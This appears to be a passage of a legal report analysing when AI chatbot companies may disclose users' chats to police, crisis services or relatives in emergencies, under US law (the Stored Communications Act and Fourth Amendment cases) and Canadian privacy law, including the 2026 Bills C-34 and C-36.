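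A disclosure that meets the terms of the emergency exception does not violate the statute. Section 2703(e) also bars lawsuits in any court against a provider for giving information in accordance with a court order, warrant, subpoena or "statutory authorization". Congress added "statutory authorization" in 2002, and the House Judiciary Committee wanted it to cover "providers that contact authorities in emergency situations". The section therefore protects companies that contact the authorities unprompted as well as those that answer emergency requests, and it should also defeat claims based on state privacy law or the user's contract. It would not protect a company that told the intended victim, because the emergency exception does not authorise that disclosure.

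As a fallback, section 2707(e) gives a complete defence, under the Act or any other law, to a company that relied in good faith on a statutory authorisation. This may help a company that got the law wrong, for instance by honestly mistaking a private hospital for a public one.

These provisions protect companies that disclose. As Moschella stressed, the exception does not require a company to look for danger or report it. But the Act provides no defence for a company that stays silent if a victim's family sues under other law.

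Witnesses at the 2005 House Judiciary Committee hearing disagreed about whether these rules would lead companies to disclose too readily. Kerr argued that "privacy is good business", and that fear of lawsuits and of losing customers would keep companies from overusing the exception. James Dempsey, then head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought companies would be inclined to disclose whatever the government asked for, because they had immunity if they disclosed, might be liable if they refused and someone was hurt, and never had to tell the customer. Dempsey's account fits the statute's text better. Kerr's depends on users finding out and suing, and Kerr conceded that such suits were extremely rare. A defendant may learn of the disclosure at trial, as Dempsey noted, but an innocent person may never hear of it.

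### What Congress learns

Section 2702(d) requires the Attorney General to report each year to the House and Senate judiciary committees. The report must give the number of accounts whose content the Justice Department received under the emergency exception, and summarise the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges. Since 2015, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, it must also give the number of accounts whose records the department received under the exception.

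Hartling (2007), a one-page letter written for the department, reported disclosures from 17 accounts in the second half of 2006. Seven investigations had closed without charges, four about bomb threats and three about a death threat. The letter does not distinguish disclosures that companies initiated from those they made on request.

The larger gap is that the rule covers only the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, so it did not cover Anthropic's disclosure to local police about the Florida user. The rule also does not require anyone to count refusals or mistaken disclosures, or to publish the report.

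In 2002 Congress required every government body that received content under the exception to tell the Attorney General within 90 days, so that the Attorney General could send Congress a single report, due in November 2003. Dempsey told the hearing in May 2005 that, as far as he knew, Congress had never received the report. The Justice Department has a poor record on similar reporting. Soghoian (2011), in *The Law Enforcement Surveillance Reporting Gap*, found that it had delivered ten years of annual reports on phone and internet monitoring in two batches, in 2004 and 2009.

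### The three cases

Case A easily fits the exception, because a reviewer can honestly believe that a life is in danger without knowing whether the weapon exists. The company may send the police the threat, the surrounding messages, and the user's name and address. It must leave it to the police to warn the target.

Case B depends on whether the situation counts as an "emergency". The company can't name a victim or a date, but that doesn't matter, since the committee's second example had no date either. Unlike the user in case B, however, the sender in that example had described a planned attack. A reviewer who reads several days of messages about gun violence and honestly concludes that someone is in danger now may refer the user. The legal justification is much weaker if the reviewer thinks the user is probably harmless and wants the police to check just in case. OpenAI's threshold of "imminent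 and credible risk" is stricter than the statute, so the company may decline to report some users whom the law would let it report.

In case C the user counts as "any person", so the company may send the chat to the police or a county crisis team. It may not send the chat to a charity's crisis line or to the sister unless the user has agreed.

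## How US courts have read the emergency exception

No court appears to have ruled on an AI company's own decision to report a user to the police. The cases on the emergency exception mostly concern phone companies that gave a detective a customer's location or call records. An AI company reporting a user would rely on nearly identical words in the statute, but it would have to recognise the danger itself rather than learn of it from the police, as the phone companies did.

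Most people who bring these cases are suspects, and some sue the company. In *Jayne v. Sprint PCS*, as summarised by Quimbee, a state prisoner sued Sprint for giving the police his call records and his phone's location when they believed he had kidnapped someone for ransom. Other suspects ask a criminal court to exclude the evidence. Judges apply different rules to the two kinds of claim, so a suspect can win one and lose the other over the same records.

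### A fire in Louisiana

Matthew Alexander's lawsuit against Verizon led to *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.* (2017), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. One morning in August 2014, a couple in West Monroe, Louisiana, put out a fire at their home. They told a detective they suspected Alexander, who had worked for the husband's company and once sued it. That afternoon, the detective phoned Verizon. He said the fire had happened at 6:30 that morning and that he needed to know where Alexander's phone had been that day, not where it was now.

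Verizon's representative sent him an emergency form. He ticked "yes" to a question about danger of death or serious injury, wrote "House was set on fire with victims inside", and certified that this was true. Verizon then sent him about three days of location, call and text-message records, but no message contents.

Prosecutors charged Alexander with aggravated arson and two counts of attempted murder. A state judge excluded the phone records, finding no emergency that excused the lack of a warrant. Alexander, representing himself, also sued Verizon for $5 million and lost. The Fifth Circuit held that Verizon could reasonably rely on a signed form from an officer who gave his title and badge number, and that it did not have to verify what he wrote. The court concluded that the Act gave Verizon both immunity from suit and a complete defence.

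The phone call was a problem for Verizon because the detective had described a fire that was already out. The judges reasoned that an emergency can last several hours beyond the crime, and that the situation could have changed between the call and the form. The second point is weak, since the form described the same fire and mentioned no new danger. The ruling therefore gives companies wide discretion to disclose user data when police put a request in writing.

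The two courts' rulings are consistent because the state judge had to decide whether the police faced an emergency, while the appeals court only had to decide whether Verizon could reasonably have thought they did.

### Honest mistakes

The Fifth Circuit held that good faith is an objective test under both the emergency exception and the separate defence. The company must have acted reasonably, whatever its employees privately believed. The judges borrowed this test from the law on suing public officials and on excluding evidence, where good faith is objective. They also thought it let wronged customers sue without making companies too afraid of lawsuits to help in an emergency. The holding is hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to drop the word "reasonably" from the exception, which the judges did not discuss.

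Other appeals courts had considered good faith only in cases about subpoenas and warrants. The Seventh and Tenth Circuits looked at whether the conduct was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit also considers what the company knew. Its territory includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, according to Justia's *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc* (2013), a company has the good-faith defence if it obeys a subpoena that looks valid and nothing irregular has put it on notice of a problem, but not if it actually knew the subpoena was invalid.

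Under either approach, an honest mistake probably also has to be reasonable. A company whose reviewer mistakes a novelist's draft for a real plan should be safe if a careful reader could have made the same mistake. The company would have a harder case if the user had typed "chapter three" at the top and the reviewer overlooked it.

The most damaging evidence would probably come from the company's own files, such as a reviewer's note that the chat was "probably fiction" or a record that the company rated the danger as low and sent the chat to the police anyway. If the company was responding to an emergency request, the warning signs would more likely be in the request itself, such as a missing badge number or a description of a crime that no longer endangers anyone.

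Verizon also argued that Alexander had to show that the company knew it was violating the Act. The court rejected this because it would make the good-faith defence redundant. It held that a company acts "knowingly" if it knows that it is giving a customer's records to the government. In the Fifth Circuit, an AI company that misunderstood the Act would therefore have to show that its mistake was reasonable. The Sixth Circuit had taken a view more favourable to companies in 2015.

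The rule that a company need not verify an officer's statement is of little use to a company that discloses a chat before any officer asks. Verizon had little besides the officer's word, but an AI company can read the rest of the conversation before it calls anyone, and a judge would probably expect it to. The court's concern about discouraging companies from disclosing is more relevant here. A company that fears a lawsuit can easily avoid making referrals, because nobody outside the company knows what it has seen.

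### When a past crime is still an emergency

The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Registe v. The State* (2012) shows how little information a company may need before disclosing records in an emergency. In July 2007 someone shot two men in the head after they had borrowed a car. The car's owner told police in Columbus, Georgia, that the men had gone to meet "Mike", and gave them Mike's phone number. A detective told the phone company, Cricket, by fax that the phone's owner was a suspect and "presents an immediate danger to any law enforcement officer" who might meet him. Cricket provided the account name and call records the next day. Police used this information to find witnesses, who led them to Michael Registe.

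The court held that Cricket had believed in good faith that there was an emergency, because the police had told it that the suspect in a killing less than a day earlier was dangerous and still at large. Under that reasoning, almost any recent murder qualifies as an emergency if the killer has not been caught.

Chief Justice Hunstein agreed that the evidence could stay in the case, but only because neither the state's law nor the SCA lets a judge exclude evidence over an improper voluntary disclosure. Hunstein warned of a "sizable loophole" that would let police send an urgent-sounding fax and hope the company asked no questions. If the disclosure was unlawful, the customer's SCA claim would presumably be against the company, so the police had "nothing to lose" by trying. Hunstein urged companies to use their own judgement.

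The Second Circuit took a stricter view of when a past killing counts as an emergency in *United States v. Caraballo* (2016), although it was applying the Constitution and not the SCA. In July 2011 police in Vermont found the body of Melissa Barratt, who had sold drugs with Frank Caraballo. Two months earlier she had told officers that he would kill her if he knew she was talking to them. The police asked Sprint to locate Caraballo's phones, and their form described him only as a "suspect in possible homicide". Sprint tracked one phone by GPS for less than two hours, and officers used the results to find and arrest him.

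The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the emergency excused the lack of a warrant. It relied on a specific danger to undercover officers and informants who had been buying drugs from Caraballo, and whom he might have discovered. It did not accept that a brutal killing by itself suggests more violence to come. The court did not decide whether police could rely on the SCA's emergency exception.

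Sprint's own procedures added to the urgency. Officers thought they could get a warrant in about six hours, but they expected Sprint to take days or weeks to act on it, because Sprint queued warrants and answered emergency requests at once. The court suggested that the officers might have done better to get the warrant and then insist on the faster service. An AI company that processes warrants quickly would give police less reason to ask for data without one.

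A later ruling by the same court, *United States v. Gilliam* (2016), helps clarify the phrase "serious physical injury". According to the opinion on Justia, Sprint had a good-faith basis for believing that it had to disclose a man's location to protect a missing child from being prostituted and seriously injured. The court did not require evidence that the man had threatened to kill the child.

In all these cases the police were already investigating a crime. The user in case B has, as far as anyone knows, only written about violence, so the rulings give a reviewer little help in deciding when words alone amount to an emergency. The House Judiciary Committee's example of an emailed terrorist plan with no date is closer to case B, but a committee's explanation carries less weight than a ruling.

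### When a company acts for the government

The SCA doesn't let a judge exclude evidence, so a defendant who wants to keep a chat out of a trial usually has to rely on the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. But the amendment applies only to the government, so when OpenAI scans chats to enforce its own rules, it is normally conducting what courts call a private search, which needs no warrant.

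The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had seen. By analogy, police can read the messages a company's reviewer has read and passed on.

The Fourth Amendment does apply if a private party searches as an "instrument or agent" of the government, a phrase from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The federal rules in that case let railways test workers for drugs but did not always require it. The Court still treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, strongly encouraged it and claimed a right to the results. Lower courts usually look at whether the government knew of or encouraged the search,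 and whether the company had its own reasons for searching.

Online companies have generally passed this test. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the defendant had used Yahoo and Facebook messages to arrange the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. Yahoo had investigated his account and shared its findings with the authorities. The Ninth Circuit held that the companies were not government agents, because they had their own business reasons for keeping such abuse off their services. It also held that neither the SCA nor the duty to report child sexual abuse material made them government agents. An AI company that looks for threats because it does not want its product used for violence can make the same argument.

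The argument gets weaker once the police ask for more. If a company sends them three threatening messages and an officer then asks it to search the user's other chats for mention of a weapon or an accomplice, the company would be making that second search for the officer. The officer would therefore need a warrant or a real emergency. A law that required companies to scan chats for threats would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, and might make it harder to use the results in court.

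It also matters whether anyone at the company has read the chat. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), Google's software had matched an uploaded file to known child abuse imagery, but no employee had opened the file. The Second Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open it, but allowed the evidence because they had acted in good faith. The Ninth Circuit had also required a warrant in 2021, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had held that none was needed. The case for a warrant seems stronger when a classifier flags a chat, because its score is only a guess about what the user means, whereas a file match identifies a known image. If a reviewer reads ten messages and the company sends a thousand, a defence lawyer could object to the police reading the other 990 without a warrant.

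### Chats after Carpenter and Chatrie

Prosecutors long had a simpler answer to such objections, the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, a person who voluntarily gives information to a bank or phone company loses Fourth Amendment protection for it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain at least seven days of those records, because the records reveal so much and people cannot realistically avoid creating them.

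On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of a user's location history was a search. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The ruling may not help Chatrie, since NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis for North Carolina lawyers, expects courts to allow the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

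The majority's reasoning helps chatbot users more than the result does. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs that "a user reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them. It considered the location data protected even though Google also used it to improve its own products. In *Snap v. Superior Court*, by contrast, a similar permission to use messages put them outside the SCA. An AI company's right to train on chats could therefore remove the statute's protection but leave the Constitution's in place.

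Before the decision, speakers at the IAPP session described by Perkins Coie said it was unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment covers chats. They argued that it should, because chats can reveal even more than a record of someone's movements. They also warned that a user's claim might be weaker if the chatbot passed data to other companies' plug-ins. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts "serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general.

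Courts will probably protect most chats, though the question is not settled. The best argument against protection is that a person who types a question into ChatGPT wants OpenAI's system to use it, whereas the Supreme Court said that location history was "not truly shared" in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. But people who ask Google to sort their email also want its system to use their data, and few users expect an employee to read their messages. Justice Gorsuch, who reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, compared it to an electronic diary, a description that fits many chats at least as well.

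*Chatrie* does not stop a company from making a referral, because the case concerned data that police had demanded. The case matters more for emergency requests. The Court kept the rule that police can search without a warrant when the need is urgent enough, but officers have to justify the urgency on the facts they had. An AI company's good faith would protect it from a lawsuit but would not necessarily keep the prosecution's evidence admissible, much as in Alexander's case.

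### The FBI's exigent letters

The FBI had already made urgent-sounding requests of the kind that worried Hunstein. Between 2003 and 2006, it sent three phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" to get phone records without legal process. A typical letter cited urgent circumstances and promised that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's Inspector General examined the letters in reports published in 2007 and 2010.

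The Inspector General found that many of the letters did not concern an emergency, and that often nobody had requested the promised subpoena. Phone company employees worked in the FBI's offices, where agents also asked for records by email, in conversation and on sticky notes. In one leak investigation, the FBI obtained the phone records of *Washington Post* and *New York Times* reporters this way.

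These findings make it harder to accept the rule that a company need not check what an officer writes. The rule works when officers are careful and honest, but the FBI's letters were often wrong for years and the companies kept answering them. The companies could have noticed that the subpoenas were not arriving. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the missing subpoenas might count as an irregularity that should put a company on notice.

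### California's review after the fact

California has tried to close the loophole by requiring court review. Under the state's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, an agency that obtains electronic information in an emergency has three court days to apply for a warrant or ask a court to approve what it did. The agency must set out the facts that made the situation an emergency, and it must destroy the information if the judge finds there was none. It must also notify the person concerned, although a judge can allow a delay.

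The duty falls on the police, so a company can answer an emergency request without preparing its own court case. The law binds only state and local agencies, and would not have applied to the FBI's letters.

A separate provision covers messages that a company volunteers. The police must destroy them within 90 days unless an exception applies, such as the consent of the sender or recipient or a court order allowing the police to keep them. A judge can make that order if the reasons for the disclosure still exist or if the messages are probably evidence of a crime. It is unclear whether a referral that a company starts in an emergency falls under the three-day rule, the 90-day rule or both. This would matter to the user in case B, because under the 90-day rule alone the police could hold several days of violent but perhaps harmless messages for three months before a judge looked at them.

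## Canada's emergency exception and the bills of 2026

Section 7(3)(e) of PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, lets a company share a chat in an emergency with anyone who needs it, including a relative or the intended victim, whereas the American exception covers only government agencies. The Canadian law also requires the company to tell the user about the disclosure in writing and without delay. Parliament is considering two bills on chatbots and privacy, and neither would remove this requirement.

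### What the emergency clause covers

PIPEDA allows disclosure to "a person who needs the information because of an emergency" that threatens someone's "life, health or security", but does not define these words. "Health" has no qualifier such as "serious", so it can include mental health. "Security" might cover a woman whose former partner keeps writing about following her home but has never threatened to injure her. The clause does not mention imminence, though "emergency" implies some urgency. Chats and records such as the user's address are both personal information, so a company does not need a separate exception for each.

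The word "needs" is the main limit on disclosure. A user's employer might want to see a suicidal message without needing it to deal with the emergency. The word probably also limits how much a company may send, because an officer looking for the user needs the threat and an address but not a year of unrelated chats.

PIPEDA leaves less room for mistakes than the Stored Communications Act, which has a good-faith test, because section 7(3)(e) does not mention the company's belief. Read literally, the section requires an actual emergency, so a company that discloses a novelist's draft because its reviewer mistook it for a plan breaks the law, however careful the reviewer was. A regulator would probably be less strict, since PIPEDA elsewhere judges companies by what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. But the clause on suspected crimes includes the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe",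 and section 7(3)(e) does not, so an aggrieved user could argue that a reasonable but mistaken belief in an emergency is not enough.

A company that loses that argument currently faces a mild penalty. The federal Privacy Commissioner can investigate a complaint and make recommendations but cannot fine the company. The user can then ask the Federal Court for damages.

### How the notice rule could deter a referral

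If a company uses the emergency clause to send the chat in case A to the police, PIPEDA requires it to notify the user in writing "without delay". If the notice arrives before the police, the user could hide the weapon or attack sooner than planned. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to hesitate, and a stronger one when the danger is greater.

The clause makes no exception for such situations. A company could wait until the police have reached the user and argue that a few hours do not count as delay, and a regulator might well agree. The argument would be much weaker if the police wanted several weeks of secrecy.

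In case B, the notice requires the company to tell a customer who may be harmless that it gave their private messages to the police, which could lead to a complaint and perhaps a news story. In case C, the user might learn from an email, at a very bad time, that the company has told their sister.

The rule ensures that an innocent user learns of the disclosure and can challenge it, which the American exception does not. The drafters may have been thinking of a hospital or bank helping a patient or customer in trouble, where prompt notice is a courtesy, rather than a company reporting a customer as a threat.

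The company must notify "the individual whom the information is about", but a threat that names its target is about the target as well as the user. Read literally, the provision would oddly require the company to write to both.

### Suspected crimes and police requests

A company can often avoid having to notify the user by using section 7(3)(d) instead. This clause lets it disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". Section 9 of PIPEDA also protects the secrecy of these reports. If the user later asks whether the company passed on their data, the company must consult the institution before answering, and the institution can object on grounds such as harm to an investigation. Section 9 does not protect emergency disclosures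 in this way.

A company can therefore report a planned murder more discreetly as a crime than as an emergency. But the crime clause is narrower, because it does not cover a call to the victim or a relative. It also requires a breach of the law, which rules out suicide and many violent fantasies. The phrase "about to be committed" requires something close to imminence, so an attack planned for six months from now fits only if the user has already committed some other offence, such as buying an illegal gun.

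When the police ask first, section 7(3)(c.1) applies. The institution must request the information, identify its "lawful authority" to obtain it and state a permitted purpose, such as investigating a crime. The clause requires neither an emergency nor notice to the user. The Supreme Court of Canada read it narrowly in *R. v. Spencer* (2014), though it had once looked like a broad permission for companies to cooperate. Police in Saskatoon had asked an internet provider, without a court order, for the name of the subscriber whose internet address was being used to share child abuse images. The court held that the request was a search and that PIPEDA had not given the police any new power to make it. Lawful authority must come from outside the clause, and the court mentioned urgent circumstances as one possible source.

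After *Spencer*, police will usually need a warrant for private chats in an ordinary investigation, but may not need one when trying to find a kidnapped child. The clause works less well for a missing person when the police do not suspect a crime. One part of it covers requests made to contact the next of kin of someone "injured, ill or deceased", but the police may not yet know whether a missing person is any of these. The company would then have to rely on the emergency clause and follow its notice rule.

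### Quebec and British Columbia

Several provinces have their own privacy laws for businesses, but PIPEDA generally still governs information that crosses a provincial or national border. An American company with a user in Montreal or Vancouver may therefore have to comply with both PIPEDA and the provincial law.

Quebec's private-sector privacy law has the more carefully drafted exception. Section 18.1 lets a company disclose information to prevent an act of violence, expressly including suicide. The company must have reasonable cause to believe there is a serious risk of death or serious bodily injury to a person or an "identifiable group", and the threat must create a sense of urgency. "Serious bodily injury" includes serious psychological injury. Until 2017 the section required an imminent danger, so Quebec, like the US Congress, decided that requirement was too strict.

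Under Quebec's section, the company may tell the person in danger, that person's representative or anyone who can come to their aid. It may share only what is necessary and has to record the disclosure, but it does not have to notify the user in writing. The section settles several matters that PIPEDA leaves open, including what the company must believe and whether it may tell the person in danger about the threat.

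British Columbia's law is closer to PIPEDA. It allows disclosure when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that "compelling circumstances" affect anyone's health or safety, and it does not restrict who may receive the information. The company must mail a notice to the user's last known address, which is awkward for a chatbot company that has only an email address. But because a letter takes days to arrive, the police may have time to act that PIPEDA's wording does not allow. A separate clause lets companies help Canadian police investigate an offence without notifying the user, but it refers to whether an offence "has taken place", so it fits poorly when an attack has not happened yet.

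| Rule | What must be at stake | Who may receive the chat | Must the company tell the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, emergency | An emergency that threatens life, health or security | Anyone who needs the information | Yes, in writing and without delay |
| PIPEDA, suspected crime | A crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit | A government institution | No |
| PIPEDA, police request | A request that gives lawful authority and a permitted purpose | The institution that asked | No |
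| Quebec, section 18.1 | A serious and urgent risk of death or serious injury from violence or suicide | The person in danger, their representative or anyone who can help | No, but it must keep a record |
| British Columbia, emergency | Compelling circumstances that affect health or safety | No stated limit | Yes, by mail |

### What the regulators have said

Canadian regulators have investigated OpenAI, but on other matters. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026) reports on a joint inquiry with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta into how the company collects, uses and discloses personal information. The regulators began the inquiry in 2023 and published the findings on 6 May 2026, three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that the federal commissioner,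 Philippe Dufresne, called the question of what duty to disclose organisations should have "a separate issue". The findings therefore offer little help to a reviewer deciding whether a chat amounts to an emergency.

An older guide to emergencies by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada is not much more helpful. It explains that privacy statutes typically let government institutions share information without consent where a law requires or authorises it. A company already knows that PIPEDA authorises disclosure in an emergency, but it needs to know when an alarming conversation becomes an emergency and whether it may ever postpone the notice.

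The OpenAI inquiry gives some idea of how the regulators might differ over a referral. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, explains in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that Dufresne found the complaint conditionally resolved after OpenAI changed its practices, while the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their statutes have different rules on consent. Dufresne calls his approach to PIPEDA "pragmatic and flexible". A commissioner with that approach might excuse a company that delayed its notice while someone was in danger, but the company would be relying on the commissioner's judgment rather than the text of the Act.

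### The three cases under present law

In case A, the company's best course is to report the planned attack to the police under PIPEDA's crime clause, which doesn't require it to notify the user. It may also warn the target under the emergency clause, but it then has to notify the user in writing, so many companies would presumably leave the warning to the police. In Quebec, section 18.1 would let the company call the target without writing to the user, though PIPEDA may also apply if the company is American.

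Disclosure in Case B is harder to justify in Canada than in the United States. Several days of messages about gun violence do not give reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen, so the crime clause probably does not apply. The emergency clause may not apply either, and the company cannot rely on its honest belief as it could under the American statute. Quebec's law requires a threat to a person or an identifiable group, and the user has not mentioned either. British Columbia's "reasonable grounds" standard would help a careful company. If the messages suggest a mental health crisis, a company might do better to focus on the user, because PIPEDA protects the user's own health as well as other people's lives. That could justify contacting a crisis service or a parent.

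The situation in case C easily fits PIPEDA's emergency clause, and the company can call the sister, a doctor or a crisis team without involving the police. It has to tell the user that it did. The crime clause does not apply because suicide is not a crime in Canada.

### Crisis help under Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026. The bill would regulate publicly available chatbots that can simulate a sustained human relationship, such as friendship or therapy. It would cover such a chatbot if its number of users reached a threshold that the cabinet would set later, or if the cabinet designated it as a significant risk. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify.

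Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to crisis services if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The services must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user deal with a human being. ChatGPT already points suicidal users to a crisis line. The bill would add the interruption and extend the referral to users who threaten others.

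The section does not require the company to tell anyone, and the user can ignore the advice. It seems best suited to case C. The user in case A has chosen a victim and a date and does not seem to be looking for a helpline, though a few such people may be ambivalent enough to call one. The trigger for suicide is also broad, because "suicidal ideation" covers passing thoughts as well as plans. Someone who wants to talk about feelings they have lived with for years could be interrupted with the same advice again and again.

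Section 51 would in practice require software to check what users write, because a chatbot can't react to an intention unless it is detected. Under section 12, the bill does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content". The two sections are mostly compatible because the bill defines harmful content by a list that does not include an adult's own suicidal thoughts.

### A published threshold but no duty to report

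Several other sections deal with the police. Section 58 requires each chatbot company to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide when to notify the police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If the company did notify any police force, the plan must give the number of notifications, name each force and describe the circumstances.

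The words "if any" show that the bill does not require a company to have a threshold. A company could report that it has no criteria and made no referrals, and still comply with this part of section 58. If it left the information out, it would face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Lying to the commission would be an offence, with a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

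Even so, the plans would fill some of the gaps in what companies now publish. For instance, the bill would require the names of the police forces, which OpenAI's published count of referrals leaves out. The public would see less than the regulator, because the published plan must leave out the circumstances of each referral and anything else that could harm an investigation. A company may also withhold confidential commercial or technical information. It could try to keep its referral criteria from the public on that ground, perhaps arguing that dangerous users would learn what to avoid writing. Section 58 also does not require companies to report how many cases they considered but did not refer, so the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI banned without telling the police, would not have appeared in the count of referrals.

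Section 17 requires the commission to issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information they should send and how. The commission must first consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and must explain its reasons to the Privacy Commissioner if it rejects their advice. Guidelines could help reviewers a lot because they could include examples that a statute cannot. But a company that ignored them would not face a penalty for that alone.

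A company that followed the guidelines might still breach PIPEDA, because guidelines do not override it. Reasonable grounds to *suspect* a *risk* is a low test, and the messages in case B might meet it. PIPEDA's crime clause requires reasonable grounds to *believe* that the information relates to a crime. If the commission recommended referring everything that met the lower test, privacy law might forbid some of those disclosures. The guidelines and the reporting rules also do not cover suicide, because they concern only harm to "another individual".

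### Whether regulations could require referrals

Section 52 is the part of the bill that could lead to a duty to refer. It would require chatbot companies to implement "any measures that are provided for by regulations" to address the same situations as section 51. The commission would write those regulations, and companies would face the same penalties for breaking them as for breaking the Act. On the ordinary meaning of the words, calling the police is a measure that addresses a user's intention to kill someone.

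Other parts of the bill suggest that section 52 does not allow a duty to report threats. If it did, the drafters would hardly have needed to call for guidelines on when companies "should" notify the RCMP. Section 128 is stronger evidence. It requires the minister to review the Act within three years after that section comes into force and to recommend whether to impose "an obligation" to notify the police, so the drafters seem to have left that decision for later.

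The consultation rules fit this reading. The commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the RCMP before issuing the section 17 guidelines, but the bill does not specifically require it to consult either one before making regulations under section 52. It would be strange to require more consultation for advice than for a binding rule on the same subject. A court would therefore have good grounds to strike down a general duty to report threats if the commission created one under section 52.

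The same objections are much weaker against a rule about suicide. The guidelines and the three-year review do not deal with suicide, so a regulation requiring companies to contact emergency services about a user in immediate danger would bypass neither. Section 52 could therefore produce a duty to refer the user in case C but not the user in case A, which is probably not what most supporters of the bill expect.

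A valid legal duty to report chats would let companies use PIPEDA's separate exception for disclosures "required by law", which does not require them to write to the user. It would also raise a constitutional question. The Canadian Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. Requiring companies to pass private chats to the police would test that protection more directly than a voluntary referral would.

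### What Bill C-36 would change

Five days after Bill C-34, the government introduced Bill C-36 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years, after two earlier bills failed to become law. The bill itself, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), would repeal Part 1 of PIPEDA, which contains all the exceptions discussed above.

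The emergency exception would remain almost word for word. In the text published by the Parliament of Canada, section 30 lets a company use personal information to act on an emergency, and section 31 lets it disclose that information to a person who needs it. The emergency must threaten the life, health or security of "any individual", rather than "an individual" as in PIPEDA, which makes it a little clearer that the person in danger need not be the user. Section 31 still does not mention what the company believes, and it still requires written notice without delay, with no exception for danger or a police investigation. Sections 43 and 44 also keep the rules on suspected crimes and police requests much the same.

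A new provision, section 18(3), would let a company disclose information without consent where it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs any foreseeable harm to the individual. The provision would not require notice of each disclosure, so a company might prefer it to section 31. The company would first have to assess the privacy risks and take steps to reduce them, but it could presumably do this once for its whole referral programme.

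Other conditions make section 18(3) a poor fit for referrals. The company must weigh its interest against the effect on the individual, and a visit from armed police is serious. The disclosure must be one that a reasonable person would expect. The company also may not disclose the information "for the purpose of influencing the individual's behaviour or decisions". Parliament presumably had advertising in mind, but a referral that aims to stop someone from killing is also an attempt to influence their behaviour.

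Bill C-36 would make mistakes much more expensive. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), by the law firm Torys, penalties could reach 3% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, and users could sue over violations. A company that wrongly shared a chat could face a large fine under Bill C-36, while one that wrongly withheld a chat would face none under Bill C-34's reporting rules. Bill C-36 leaves the emergency wording unchanged, which matters more when penalties are this high.

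### Where the bills stand

MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left on Bill C-34 and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. Bill C-36 had its first reading on 15 June 2026, and PIPEDA stays in force unless Parliament passes that bill.

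Marc Miller, the minister behind Bill C-34, has cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. Supporters argue that twenty years of self-regulation have failed. *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reported that some, including young people, had asked the government to strengthen the bill. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's children's hospital, told the committee that the government should also make mental health services more widely available. That matters for section 51 because a chatbot can direct a user to a person only if one is available. The provinces, not the federal government, are mainly responsible for those services.

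Much of the opposition concerns the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but some also applies to the police provisions. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that the government has left dozens of important questions to later regulations and to a commission that does not yet exist. Section 52 is an example, since members of Parliament are voting on a power without knowing whether anyone will use it to require referrals. The JCCF (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that Bill C-34 further threatens privacy and that both PIPEDA and its proposed replacement are weak. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler sets out the campaign group OpenMedia's case for a more independent commission and for safety plans that protect users' rights.

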